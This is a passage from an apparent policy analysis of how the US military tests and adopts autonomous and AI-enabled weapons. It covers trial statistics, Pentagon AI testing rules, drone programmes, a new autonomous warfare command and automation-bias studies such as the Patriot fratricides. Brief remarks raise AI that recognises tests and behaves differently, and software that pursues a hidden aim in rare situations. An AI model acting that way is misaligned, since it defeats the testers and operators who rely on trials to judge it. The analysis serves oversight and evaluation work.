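The rule also depends on the trials resembling real use. The 1997 GAO report describes tests of the Javelin, an anti-tank missile that soldiers carry into battle. The operational test office insisted that troops carry the missiles a realistic distance before firing them. Some then failed to leave the launch tube because of a badly designed wiring harness, which the Army redesigned. If testers had fired 300 missiles straight from the crate without a failure, they would have calculated a failure rate below 1 percent, but that result would have applied only to missiles that had not been carried.

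Experienced soldiers can list most of the things that might matter for a Javelin, including rough handling, cold and mud. A drone that searches ten square kilometres by itself will meet combinations of conditions that nobody listed. If ten features of the scene matter, such as light, dust, camouflage and civilian traffic, and each can take five forms, there are nearly ten million combinations. Testers can use combinatorial testing to cover every pair of conditions at least once in a few dozen trials. This will expose a drone that fails in dust at dusk, but it may miss one that fails in dust at dusk only when the tank is beside a lorry.

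An enemy makes the problem worse by choosing the conditions. If a drone fails in 1 percent of scenes and the enemy learns which ones, it can create those scenes every time. Drones with the same software also do not fail independently, so a thousand of them may all make the same mistake in front of the same decoy. Finally, the calculation assumes that the system behaves in a trial as it would in use, which may not be true of an AI model that can recognise a test.

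Even the Sergeant York's evaluators struggled over what to count as a trial. The test centre that found the gun ineffective thought 51 trials were too few, and gave more weight to the gun's about 1,200 opportunities to engage an aircraft. But opportunities within the same half-hour shared a crew, a vehicle and the weather, so they provided less information than 1,200 separate trials would have.

### What the guidance on AI adds

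The Department of Defense's main rules for operational testing of AI are in *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024). The manual appears to remain in force, since in August 2026 the Pentagon's operational testing office (DOT&E) still cited the manual's parent instruction on its website as a basis for its work.

Some of the manual's requirements address the problem of resemblance. Testers must keep a set of data that the developers never see, so that nobody can tune the system to the test. This set must include examples unlike the training data, so that testers can see how the system performs when conditions change. Test plans must specify how often engineers retrain the model, because training twice on the same data can produce two models that behave differently. Live-fire testers must try to attack the AI by poisoning its data, fooling its sensors or extracting information from it.

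Evaluators must also assess how well operators can predict what the system will do, and whether they notice and react when it does something unexpected. Programmes need a plan for monitoring the system after fielding, with criteria that trigger new tests, and testers must record any emergent behaviour, meaning behaviour that nobody programmed. For ethics, the manual refers testers to a "responsible AI" toolkit for ways to show that a system meets the department's five principles. The manual also makes the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office responsible for guidance on testing AI across the department.

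However, the manual excludes "reinforcement learning, generative AI, and other advanced types of AI" until testers have mature procedures for them. It concentrates on supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, such as pictures marked "tank" or "not tank". It would cover the drone's image recogniser, but not the language-model agents that Army Cyber Command is training or a system like the coin-seeking agent, which learned by trial and error. The excluded types include those that worry people most about takeover. They are still subject to testing under the manual's parent document, the Department of Defense's *DoD Instruction 5000.98* (2024), which applies to the department's systems in general.

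Guidance for the earlier, developmental stage has grown as well. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) came out in February, and a companion on autonomous systems followed in September. According to the department's own *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems* web page, comprehensive testing has become challenging for many AI components, and the methods and tools are still emerging.

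### Do bad results change decisions?

About two-thirds of the programmes that went through operational tests in fiscal 2014 showed significant problems, new or old, according to DOT&E's *Problem Discovery Affecting OT&E*. Roughly half of the newly found problems with effectiveness could not have been found in developmental tests, because they appeared only in realistic combat conditions. In its report for the following year, the office complained that many programmes entered operational testing with serious problems that earlier tests had found and nobody had fixed (DOT&E).

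The best evidence that these findings slow weapons down is in DOT&E's *Reasons Behind Program Delays* (2018), which lists delayed programmes and the causes of each delay. Of the 39 Army programmes on the list, 31 were delayed at least partly because testing had exposed a fault. Eight of the 39 were cancelled, and testing had found faults in five of those. Most programmes had several causes of delay, so the delays can't be attributed to testing alone. The list also comes from the test office itself, and it leaves out programmes that tested badly but went ahead on time, so it can't show how often a bad result leads to a delay.

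A weapon can fail testing and still reach troops. In March 2009, testers found Spider, a networked landmine system that a soldier controls from a distance, neither effective nor suitable, largely because soldiers could not work its complicated software. The Army still fielded 66 of them that year under an urgent release. The bad result did delay full production, which the Army held back until a test in November 2012 showed that soldiers could use the system. By then it was seven years behind schedule.

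A 2008 report to Congress identified 23 deficiencies in the Stryker Mobile Gun System, an armoured vehicle with a 105-millimetre cannon. The Pentagon refused full production, and in 2013 the Army gave up on buying more, but by then it had 138. The Patriot PAC-3 missile system missed some of its main requirements in a 2002 test, so officials put off the decision on full production, and they were still putting it off more than a decade later. Meanwhile, the Army kept buying missiles in two-year batches and testing software improvements. It used Patriot in Iraq in 2003 and relied on it as one of its main air defences, even though the system had not been cleared for full production.

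The military sometimes approves a weapon despite known faults. In May 2019, *Major Problems Persist With JLTV, Zumwalt Destroyer, GAO Finds* reported that testers had judged the Joint Light Tactical Vehicle, a replacement for many of the military's Humvees, able to protect its crew but "not operationally suitable" because of poor reliability, heavy maintenance and safety shortcomings. The Army approved full production the next month. This may have been reasonable, since a vehicle that breaks down too often can still be safer than the one it replaces. A decision-maker could use the same reasoning to approve an AI system that usually works.

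Testing often changes a weapon or limits its use, which a count of cancellations misses. After six failed intercepts in a row, engineers spent five years redesigning the THAAD missile-defence interceptor. The Air Force wanted to delay a large parachute drop from its C-17 transport until after the decision on full production, but the operational test office forced the trial. It showed that turbulence behind the aircraft could collapse parachutes. The C-17 went into service, but the Army withheld approval for mass drops from C-17s in close formation, which might have killed paratroopers.

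The office also tends to win arguments about how much testing is enough. Service officials told GAO in 2015 that they had had significant disputes with the office over 42 of 454 programmes. Auditors examined ten of the worst and found that the office had a valid concern in every one, and that most ended, or looked likely to end, in its favour. One dispute still open at the time was over when to test how well the new aircraft carrier *Gerald R. Ford* withstood the shock of nearby explosions. The Navy wanted to wait until after the ship's first deployment, but it ran the test in 2021, before the ship deployed.

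### What testing costs

Programme managers have complained for decades that testers ask for too much. In 1993 a Pentagon advisory panel said the operational test office promoted unnecessary oversight and demanded excessive detail in reports. Two years later some members of Congress tried to abolish the office, and Senator David Pryor protested the attempt in the Congressional Record (1995).

The direct costs of testing are smaller than the complaints suggest. In the office's study of 78 programmes, operational testing cost on average about 1 percent as much as acquiring the weapon, and only seven programmes needed more than 1.5 percent (DOT&E (2011)). An independent assessment ordered by the Pentagon's acquisition chief in the same year found no significant evidence that testers typically added unplanned cost or delay. In the office's list of delayed Army programmes, problems with running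 the tests contributed in only four of 39 cases. The office usually tells its critics that delays come from faults in the weapon rather than from the tests that find them, a reply Inside Defense quoted from an earlier edition of the analysis.

This argument has some merit, but it doesn't fully answer the critics. A commander who needs a weapon this month still has to wait, whoever the Pentagon blames for the delay. And although the average cost is 1 percent, some tests are very expensive. The office wanted the Navy to test a new destroyer's defences on an unmanned ship, because firing realistic missiles at a crewed one would be too dangerous. Early estimates put the extra cost at $320 million to $470 million. Weapons without crews should be easier to test safely. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, recommended that the Pentagon adapt its test safety rules to them, since a crash puts fewer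 lives at risk.

Small attack drones could still be expensive to test in proportion to their price. The office found that testing takes a larger share of the budget when a programme is cheap, and that costs rise when a trial uses up the item. Both conditions apply to a drone that explodes on its target. Showing that it picks the wrong vehicle less than 1 percent of the time could use up about 300 drones, and 300 more if engineers change the targeting software so much that the earlier runs no longer count. Testers can save drones by flying them without warheads or by running the software in a simulator, but they then have to show that the simulator is enough like a battlefield.

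## Do pilots and their services resist autonomous aircraft, and does the resistance last?

A weapon reaches testing only if some part of the military wants it. Autonomous aircraft compete with pilots for missions and money, and pilots hold many of the top posts in the Air Force and in naval aviation. Military culture is therefore most likely to slow autonomous machines in aviation.

### Theories of military change

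In *The Sources of Military Doctrine* (1984), the political scientist Barry Posen studied France, Britain and Germany between the world wars and concluded that armed forces rarely reform themselves, because officers prefer routines they know. Civilian leaders force the military to reform when they are frightened by a growing threat or a defeat, and dissident officers often supply the expertise. If Posen is right, air forces will neglect pilotless aircraft in quiet years and buy them when a defense secretary insists.

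Stephen Rosen argued in *Winning the Next War* (1991) that civilians play a smaller part in military innovation. He thought peacetime innovation depends on respected senior officers who create a new route to promotion, so that young specialists in the new way of fighting can rise to command. The US Navy did this for aviators before the Second World War. On this view, an order from a defense secretary will achieve little unless people who work with autonomous aircraft can become generals.

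Michael Horowitz, who later oversaw the revision of Directive 3000.09, put more weight on practical burdens. According to his "adoption-capacity theory", described in Steckler's *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (2026), how fast an organisation adopts a technology depends on money and on how much the organisation must change to use it at scale. A drone that helps a fighter squadron do its existing job should therefore arrive sooner than one that replaces the squadron, even if both cost the same.

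All of these theories can explain a slow start even if nobody distrusts the machine. An officer may oppose a drone because he thinks it will crash or because it will take his squadron's budget, and an outside observer would see the same delay in either case.

### The Air Force and Predator

Budgets and immature technology go a long way towards explaining why the US Air Force put its Vietnam-era drones into storage, though pilots' pride may have made the decision easier. In *Air Force UAVs: The Secret History* (2010), Thomas Ehrhard, a retired Air Force colonel, found the popular story that pilots held drones back because they loved flying much too simple. The Air Force flew more than 3,400 missions during the Vietnam War with the Lightning Bug, a jet-powered reconnaissance drone. Intelligence agencies paid for much of the early work on drones, but when their funding ran out in the 1970s,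 the Air Force had to fund the aircraft itself. They were expensive to operate, navigated poorly and competed with satellites and crewed planes.

Predator, a slow propeller-driven drone, first flew over Bosnia in 1995. The Air Force took charge of it the next year at the urging of its chief of staff, a fighter pilot who did not want the Army to run it. His push showed rivalry with the Army but little sign of hostility to drones. Still, the fleet grew slowly until the attacks of September 11, 2001. In October 2001, the operational test office reported that Predator was neither effective nor suitable, partly because it was unreliable and struggled in bad weather, but Predators were firing missiles in Afghanistan that same month.

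The drone suited that war because it could watch a building for most of a day and the Taliban had little that could shoot it down. It would have fared badly against a modern air force; an Iraqi fighter shot one down in 2002. So an officer preparing for war with China had a legitimate reason to spend the money on something else.

Defense Secretary Robert Gates had less patience with this reasoning. In a speech at the Air War College in April 2008, he said that getting more surveillance aircraft to Iraq and Afghanistan had been "like pulling teeth" because people were "stuck in old ways of doing business". He set up a task force that answered to him. By 2011 the Air Force kept about 50 drone patrols in the air around the clock, several times as many as when he took office. Part of the earlier delay came from real shortages of crews, ground stations and satellite capacity rather than stubbornness.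 But these shortages eased once a civilian responsible for fighting a war made fixing them a priority, much as Posen would expect.

A pilot on the ground flew Predator by remote control, so none of this was a dispute about autonomy. The clearest sign of attachment to piloting is that the Air Force kept landing Predators by hand when the Army's version could land itself. Hand landings caused many of the crashes, so in this case the Air Force's culture led it to resist automation that would have made the aircraft safer.

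Drone crews also had lower standing than other pilots. Bradley Hoagland, an Air Force colonel, reported in a 2013 Brookings Institution paper that their rate of promotion to major had been 13 percent lower over five years. This was partly because crews flew so much that they had little time for the courses that promotion boards value. Status mattered too. In February 2013 the Pentagon created a medal for drone and cyber operators that ranked above the Bronze Star. Veterans and members of Congress objected, and a new defense secretary cancelled it within about two months. The Air Force had by then created a separate career field for drone pilots, the kind of step Rosen thought necessary, but a career field does not help much if its members seldom get promoted.

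### A tanker for the Navy and a helper for the Army

In July 2013 the Navy's X-47B, an experimental jet with no pilot, landed itself on an aircraft carrier, one of the hardest things a naval aviator does. In 2015 it refuelled in the air. The Navy had been planning a successor for surveillance and strikes, and officials argued for years about how stealthy and well armed it should be. The Pentagon settled the argument in its February 2016 budget request, which turned the project into a refuelling tanker, later named the MQ-25.

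The X-47B had met its main goals at sea, so failed tests don't explain the change. Critics suspected that naval aviators were protecting their own missions, and a tanker does threaten far fewer careers than a robotic bomber. But the Navy also needed tankers. Its crewed Super Hornets spent perhaps a fifth or more of their flights refuelling other jets, and a drone that took over this work would free them to fight. A stealthy strike aircraft would have cost much more. The Navy's civilian leadership wasn't on the pilots' side either. Navy Secretary Ray Mabus had said in 2015 that the F-35 would almost certainly be the last crewed strike fighter the department bought. The Navy chose the drone that required the least reorganisation, which fits Horowitz's theory well but is weaker evidence that aviators were defending their culture.

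The Army offers a stronger case. It first paired drones with helicopters in Iraq in 2006. The commander of the brigade involved told Steckler, a former Army aviation officer, that missions succeeded up to 95 percent of the time when the aircraft worked together, compared with 80 percent when they worked alone. Yet when the Army attached Shadow surveillance drones to Apache attack helicopter units from 2014, it used them mainly as extra eyes for the pilots rather than giving them a larger role. In 2016 Major General Michael Lundy, who ran the Army's aviation centre, dismissed the idea of investing in more drones. "You get too big and you start taking away from manned platforms", he said. Budgets were tight, so he had to choose, but he was defending crewed aircraft's share of the money and didn't claim that the drones were unsafe or unproven.

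The pairing worked badly. The Shadow was becoming obsolete, and some units left theirs at home when they deployed because better surveillance aircraft were available. But the Army kept the pairing until 2025, and was still publishing papers praising it in 2024, months after announcing that it would end. Steckler blames a culture that promotes people who report success and gives junior leaders few ways to report trouble. The Army named his squadron its top aviation battalion in 2021, partly for the squadron's commitment to the pairing.

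A culture like this is a poor safeguard against unverified AI. It may keep a new machine out for years, but once senior officers have committed to the machine, the same habits keep it in service after its users no longer find it useful.

### AI pilots and robot wingmen

The Predator and the Shadow relied on people to fly or direct them. The X-62A, an F-16 that the Air Force modified to be flown by software, is a better test of attitudes to autonomy. AI programs first flew it in December 2022, and in September 2023 it took part in mock dogfights against a crewed F-16. Safety pilots sat in the cockpit and could take over, but the Air Force said they did not need to during the dogfights. Some of the software had learned by trial and error in simulators. The Pentagon's main manual on operational testing of AI still does not cover AI that learns this way. Frank Kendall, then the Air Force secretary,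 rode in the aircraft in May 2024 and told the Associated Press that he would trust the AI to decide whether to launch weapons.

The Air Force has been more careful with the drones it is buying. Collaborative Combat Aircraft, or CCAs, are jet-powered drones that will fly alongside crewed fighters. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Air Force Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA)* (2025), officials expect each to cost about a third as much as a crewed fighter, and the Air Force has described them in a report as enhancing crewed aircraft, not replacing them. Planners set an early target of 1,000 by assigning two drones to each of about 500 advanced fighters, so the size of the drone fleet depended on the number of pilots.

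The Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA) programme has moved quickly. In June 2026 the U.S. Air Force announced production contracts for General Atomics' FQ-42 and Anduril's FQ-44, four months ahead of schedule, and planned to buy more than 150 aircraft by the end of the decade (*Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts*). By September the goal was at least 500 by 2032 (Trevithick, 2026, *Fleet Of At Least 500 Collaborative Combat Aircraft By 2032*). A prototype of Anduril's aircraft fired an air-to-air missile at a simulated target in July, and on December 2 Singsit (2026) reported that the General Atomics aircraft had launched the same kind of missile (*YFQ-42 CCA launches AIM-120 from internal bay*).

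A CCA runs on two kinds of software. Flight autonomy keeps the aircraft safely in the air. Mission autonomy works out how to carry out a pilot's basic directions, for instance by changing course to avoid a no-fly zone (Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Working with Collins, Shield AI to Build Autonomy Software*). The aircraft can make many choices about how to fly a mission, but a person decides whether to shoot. In the July test, the drone fired only after a human operator had authorised it (Air Data News' *US Air Force fires missile from YFQ-44A drone for first time*).

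It is less certain how long that limit will last. In a statement that ASDNews republished as *CCA Program Progresses Through Deliberate Weapons Integration* (2026), the Air Force promises that a human will keep authority over weapons release "throughout development and testing", but the promise does not explicitly cover war. If the Air Force wanted CCAs to choose their own targets, Directive 3000.09 would normally require a senior review. The aircraft itself might not need to change, because the Air Force buys the mission software separately so that it can replace one company's program with another's. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress may want to weigh the risks of relying more on autonomy as the software becomes faster than people.

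Pilots don't seem to be fighting the programme. At a conference in early 2026, three Air Force officials said pilots' demands had changed as they practised with the software, often in simulators. *An Inside Look at the Air Force’s Robot Wingmen* (Cantwell, 2026) reports that pilots first wanted as much information as possible and detailed control over the drones, but asked for less data as they gained confidence, which left them with less to keep track of. The officials also wanted the software to explain its actions after a flight "in pilot language". Lieutenant Colonel Matthew Jensen, who commands the unit working out how to use CCAs, compared the software to a student pilot who must learn to stay in an assigned space and avoid other aircraft before trying anything harder (Air & Space Forces Magazine, *CCA’s AI Pilots Step into the Spotlight*).

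This is real caution about a machine's behaviour, and the Air Force has backed it with some money. Under the June contracts, it pays a software company the full licence fee only if the product meets operators' needs. But pilots can judge only what they have seen. If a program flew well on every practice mission, they would trust it as readily as a sound one, even if it pursued a different aim in some rare situation.

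Self-interest also helps to explain the welcome. According to *The Drones Are Coming to Red Flag*, a post on the commercial aviation blog MiGFlug, Kendall said he had asked a pilot who was developing tactics for CCAs why there was not more resistance. The pilot answered, "Sir, these things are going to save our lives." One second-hand remark doesn't establish what fighter pilots think, but it makes sense that they would accept a machine that takes on the most dangerous part of the mission and leaves them in command.

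The standing of drone crews may be improving too. Jensen, a drone pilot, set up the experimental unit with an F-35 pilot. In the Air & Space Forces Association's *Integrating CCAs into the Operational Force*, he said the combination "kind of sounds like the start of a bad joke". His unit is now considering what "autonomous fighter squadrons" would look like and whether they need their own specialists. Rosen would consider these personnel questions a better guide to the future than the missile tests.

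### Autonomous Warfare Command

Hegseth has chosen not to wait for the services. Part of the reason may be Replicator, a Biden administration project that aimed to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems by August 2025 but had delivered only hundreds of drones by then. Two officials who worked on it told Steckler that bureaucracy was a key cause of the shortfall. The project used the services' existing money, so the services made it use their existing contracts, and a committee of the services chose the aircraft. Many were Switchblades, which cost about $100,000 each and had already struggled in Ukraine.

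On September 30, 2026, Hegseth announced the Autonomous Warfare Command, or AutoWarCom, which a four-star officer will lead. It is to have "service-like authorities", according to *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). The Army, Navy, Air Force and other US services recruit, train and equip forces, and combatant commands use them in operations. A command with service-like authorities can do some of both. The best-known precedent is US Special Operations Command, which buys its own specialised equipment. Congress created it in the 1980s over the Pentagon's objections, after a failed attempt to rescue American hostages in Iran.

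A temporary team called Project Agincourt has a year to prepare the new command, which is due to reach an initial working capability by October 1, 2027. Owen West, a former Marine and Goldman Sachs energy trader, leads the team with Max Strasiser, a senior enlisted Navy SEAL who has developed unmanned systems. Both report directly to Hegseth. This resembles Posen's account of a civilian leader who works through unconventional officers. The plan also partly fits Rosen's theory, because Hegseth announced new occupational specialties in every service to give "autonomous warfighters" a career path.

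In a November 30 memo, West and Strasiser gave themselves until the end of December to consult Congress on the command's powers over buying and its service-like authorities, and until January 7 to nominate a commander. Vincent reports that a new combatant command requires legislation. West and Strasiser write that if Congress doesn't provide it, Hegseth "can delegate available authorities as necessary". He could therefore move some of the planned powers without a new law, though probably not all.

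Money may be a bigger obstacle. The Pentagon's budget request for fiscal 2027 included about $54 billion for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which had previously received about $226 million, according to Inside Government Contracts, a law firm's blog. But the money to start AutoWarCom is supposed to come from a separate budget bill that may not pass (Myers (2026), in *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth’s new autonomous command*). The services will also keep a role, since each is to set up its own component of the command.

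Most published objections concern an earlier Senate proposal for a robotics command, but many would apply to Hegseth's version. Responsible Statecraft's *Critics slam idea to create US combatant command for robots* quotes analysts who expect another expensive headquarters that would duplicate existing work. Brandon Carr of the Quincy Institute, a think tank that favours military restraint, argues that robots will become part of soldiers' personal equipment, so small units should control them. David Deptula of the Mitchell Institute, which receives money from weapons contractors, fears that a central command would respond too slowly to the commanders who need its drones.

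These critics mostly worry that the command would be wasteful or would slow adoption, but two objections bear more directly on unverified AI. Justin Logan of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, predicts that such a command would become a "sales team" for autonomous systems. Dan Grazier of the Stimson Center warns that troops will lose the skills to fight without the machines, leaving them helpless if an enemy disrupted the systems. Losing those skills would also make it much harder to switch the machines off for any other reason. West and Strasiser's description of the command's mission, as Vincent quotes it, covers rapid building, cost and combat power but does not mention testing. Testers could still reject what the command buys, but they would be opposing a four-star officer whose job is to get autonomous systems into use.

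### Distrust or self-interest?

Most of the resistance in these cases was a defence of jobs, budgets and familiar ways of fighting. If the objectors had mainly distrusted unverified machines, better evidence should have changed their minds. But the Navy dropped its strike drone after successful trials, the Army kept the Shadow after units had found it inadequate, and the Air Force resisted automatic landing even though it was safer. Some objections were sound, especially that a slow drone would not survive against a strong enemy, but they were about what the aircraft could do in a particular war and seldom about whether anyone understood its software.

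This resistance can last for decades in peacetime because the same people control promotions and spending year after year, but it can also give way quickly. Steckler expects that an all-out war with a country like China would lower most of the barriers to military AI, though some technical and industrial problems would remain, along with the difficulty of integrating the new tools at scale. In Ukraine, according to an analyst he interviewed, senior leaders at first dismissed small racing-style drones as too primitive, until demand from the front overrode them. A determined defense secretary can also overcome resistance, as Gates did. None of these changes happens because someone has verified the machines.

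People also defend only the jobs they value. A fighter pilot may object to a drone that replaces pilots, but few officers build their identity around merging spreadsheets or watching network logs, work that general-purpose AI agents are starting to do. Self-interest used to slow the adoption of autonomous systems, but it will encourage adoption once a four-star command and thousands of specialists depend on those systems for their budgets and promotions.

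## Do operators trust automated weapons too little or too much?

Once a military service has bought an automated weapon, the last person who can refuse to act on its output is often a sergeant or junior officer at a screen. American troops have told researchers that they are wary of such machines. But people can be wary of a machine and still act on its output, and in 2003 Patriot missile crews shot down two friendly aircraft after false warnings from their own system.

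Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. Researchers call the opposite error algorithm aversion, which is the tendency to reject a machine's advice despite good evidence that it would help.

### What troops have said in surveys

In 2014 and early 2015, the political scientists Julia Macdonald and Jacquelyn Schneider surveyed about 450 American controllers and observers, who call in air strikes from the ground or help to find targets. When the enemy was close and a strike could easily hit friendly troops, almost 90 percent preferred an aircraft with a pilot aboard to a drone. *Trust, Confidence, and the Future of Warfare* (Macdonald and Schneider, 2018) distinguishes confidence, the belief that a drone can do the job, from trust, the willingness to use one. The survey provided little evidence that experience builds trust, as controllers who had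 directed armed drones in combat did not favor them significantly more than the others did.

These drones had pilots too, but they flew them from far away, and some of the distrust was aimed at the pilots rather than at any software. According to the survey, as quoted in a War on the Rocks critique, some troops pictured drone pilots as "coffee-drinking gamers" with no emotional tie to the soldiers below. The aircraft also had real drawbacks. A reply from CNAS (2018) noted that drone pilots saw the battlefield as if through a "soda straw", and argued that better drones could solve many of the troops' concerns.

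Anderson, Blair and colleagues (2018), in *Trust, Troops, and Reapers*, objected that controllers did not behave as the survey implied. In the fight against Islamic State in Sirte, Libya, more than 70 percent of strikes by Reaper drones were "danger close", meaning near enough to friendly troops to put them at significant risk of injury, and some landed within 25 metres of them. The critics included senior drone pilots, who had an interest in defending their aircraft, and the strikes may not show trust, because a controller under fire may use whatever aircraft is overhead. But the survey had recruited people by referral rather than at random, and it closed just as the campaign against Islamic State was giving many controllers much more experience with drones, so their attitudes may have changed.

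Paul Lushenko, an Army officer who teaches at the Army War College, asked about AI more directly in an October 2023 survey of nearly 100 senior officers at the Army and Naval War Colleges. The military draws its generals and admirals from such officers. Each officer read nine invented scenarios in which US forces used a new AI-enabled technology in a large war. Lushenko randomly varied nine features, including the technology's purpose, its precision, how much control people kept and how many civilians died. The officers rated their trust from 1 to 5, and he converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1.

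*AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports average trust of 0.59 for fully autonomous technology and 0.68 when humans and machines shared control. Trust fell further when a fully autonomous system carried out strikes, and was lowest, at 0.47, in scenarios with the most civilian deaths. One officer wrote, "I will never fully trust AI, no matter how good it is", then added that AI was a big part of the future.

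The average officer leaned slightly towards trusting even the fully autonomous systems, scoring them just above the scale's midpoint of 0.5. Lushenko gave the officers each system's precision and death toll as facts. In a real war, they would have to rely on someone else's claim about the precision, and they would learn the death toll only afterwards, if at all.

In November 2023 Lushenko put the same kind of scenarios to nearly 500 officer cadets at American universities. According to the Modern War Institute's *Trust but Verify*, the cadets trusted AI more than the senior officers did. They were also more willing to work with systems that misidentified targets more often, particularly when those systems contributed most to the mission. The comparison is rough because the officers were a convenience sample. It also can't show whether the cadets will grow warier with age or still hold these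 views when they are in command.

### Experiments on following AI advice

Asking people whether they trust AI is less informative than watching them use it. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's. They had seven or ten seconds to judge from the shape of the partly hidden wings and tail. In most rounds, participants then received a suggestion from an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst" and could change their answer. The suggestion was right or wrong at random.

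People with moderate knowledge and experience of AI were the most likely to switch their answers after AI advice. Their estimated chance of switching was 25 percent, compared with 20 percent for people with the least knowledge and experience and 16 percent for those with the most. People also switched more often when the picture was harder to read. Switching is not always automation bias, because somebody who changes a wrong answer on good advice has used the AI well.

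A newer experiment, reported in *What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), separates the two. In May 2025, 236 cadets at West Point, the Army's academy, did the same task, and their results were compared with those of 702 people from the earlier sample who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where a careful participant could check the answer, the cadets switched to a wrong answer from the AI in 3.9 percent of trials, against 9 percent for the comparison group. Those figures include rounds in which the AI was right. When it was wrong, the estimated rates were about 8 percent for cadets and 18 percent for the comparison group.

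Kahn and colleagues think military education and training with AI may explain the difference, though they can't prove it. The cadets started out better at identifying aircraft, getting 77 percent of the practice rounds right compared with the public's 52 percent, but they still did better after a statistical adjustment for this. However, the public had taken the test in 2022, when fewer people had used AI tools. The test also didn't put either group under the pressure of being tired, frightened or responsible for a life.

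The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 percent of trials, which would suggest strong algorithm aversion. This figure is probably too high, because it seems to include people whose first answer already agreed with the AI and who had no reason to switch. The number of trials counted closely matches the total number of easy rounds with AI advice.

Cadets switched in 8.5 percent of trials when the researchers described the adviser, human or AI, as having "undergone extensive testing and training", but in only 4.6 percent when it was "still undergoing testing". Trusting a tested adviser more is sensible, but in this experiment the label had no connection with whether the advice was correct, so the cadets' extra trust was based only on a description.

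### How Patriot shot down two friendly aircraft

The Army initially distrusted Patriot's automatic mode. When it fielded the system in 1984, its guidance told crews not to use that mode. John Hawley, an Army psychologist who worked on Patriot for more than 35 years, explains the system's two modes in *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017). In semi-automatic mode, Patriot cannot fire until an operator authorises it, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. Engineers had adapted the automatic mode from Safeguard, a system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works at lower altitudes, among many friendly aircraft, where it is much easier to misidentify a target.

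The Army abandoned that caution during the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq's Scud missiles came too fast for people to manage each step of an interception, so crews switched to automatic mode, and the Army was delighted with the results. Hawley wrote a paper in 1992 warning that operators would trust the system too much and lose the ability to step in. His warning had no effect, and the Army went on to shorten training and put less experienced people in the crews. An Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) acknowledged that twelve years of concentrating on ballistic missiles had weakened some of the skills officers needed to keep track of aircraft.

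During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot missile crews watched icons on a screen that showed what the computer had concluded about each object, according to MIT Technology Review. Patriot could also send a coded signal asking an aircraft to identify itself as friendly. A reporter who travelled with one battery, quoted in *Patriot = H.A.L.?* (2004), said the crew saw incoming missiles that did not exist and American aircraft labelled as missiles. At least some operators had reason to doubt the screen.

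On March 23, a British Tornado jet was returning to its base in Kuwait when a Patriot battery classified it as an anti-radiation missile. Such missiles home in on radar, so it appeared to the crew to be heading straight for them. They got no reply identifying the aircraft as friendly. A British inquiry later found that they had about a minute to decide and could not see the wider air picture because some of their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The rules allowed them to fire in self-defence, and they shot down the jet, killing both airmen.

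Commanders responded by keeping launchers on standby while the batteries stayed in automatic mode, so that nothing could fire until somebody had taken a second look. On April 2, radar interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile. The tactical director at battalion headquarters wanted to prepare for a possible shot and ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He either did not know that the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot it in the rush. The first launcher to become ready fired at once, and the pilot of a US Navy F-18 was killed. Hawley believes that the interceptor searched for a ballistic missile that was not there and found the plane instead.

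Two of Patriot's 11 engagements in the war, or 18 percent, were against friendly aircraft, a rate that the U.S. Army Research Laboratory called unacceptable. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the defense secretary, noted that Patriot had also engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, and almost certainly succeeded each time. It added that coalition aircraft had flown 41,000 missions past as many as 60 Patriot units, which gave the system millions of chances to misjudge a friendly aircraft. So a fault could be far too rare to show up in a few hundred trials and still kill people within weeks.

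The board attributed the shootdowns to several causes. The friend-or-foe signal had "performed very poorly", as it had in many earlier exercises. Batteries shared too little information with other radars and aircraft. The Army had also trained operators to trust the software, which was largely automatic and suited to a heavy missile attack, but in this war friendly flights outnumbered enemy missiles by more than 4,000 to one. The board recommended giving operators more control. Jeffrey Ding's *Machine Failing* (2024) uses the shootdowns to argue that flaws in how the military buys and develops software contribute to accidents that investigators might otherwise blame on crews.

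Hawley was more doubtful about relying on operators. An Army board wanted to reprimand the tactical director for failing to abort the missile in flight, but Hawley thought the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. In his experience, officials claimed "positive human control" over a weapon when they had little more than "a warm body" at the console. People are bad at watching a machine that nearly always works and then taking over within seconds, and he thought it unreasonable to expect them to do so reliably.

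The Army added checks before a launch, accepted that the system could be wrong, and taught trainees to question how Patriot had classified a track. But in 2017 Hawley reported that training was not much longer than before, and that the Army still moved people to other jobs before they became expert. In tests of new Patriot software, crews still made similar mistakes, especially when events did not follow the script.

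### Why wary people defer

The Patriot crew that fired on the Tornado had about a minute to judge one icon on a screen, whereas an officer answering a survey can take as long as he likes to think about a whole class of machines. The crew could have doubted Patriot and still fired, because even if they had thought the screen was wrong one time in five, they would have believed that a missile was probably about to hit them. From outside, such a decision is hard to tell apart from blind trust.

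Operators also find it tiring to stay doubtful. The general who asked for Hawley's help after the shootdowns described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". A research review cited by Kahn and colleagues found that people caught fewer errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Operators may therefore scrutinize a more reliable system less, and they will have had less practice at noticing when it goes wrong.

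Experience can raise or lower trust. Reaper crews earned trust by hitting targets close to friendly troops. The Army came to trust Patriot after using it against Scuds in 1991, then carried that trust into a later war with far more friendly aircraft in the sky. People seem to become less deferential to AI only once they know a fair amount about it. This is a problem for a military that is introducing AI quickly, because many new users will know just enough to feel comfortable with it.

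### Does a wary operator make a fielded system safer?

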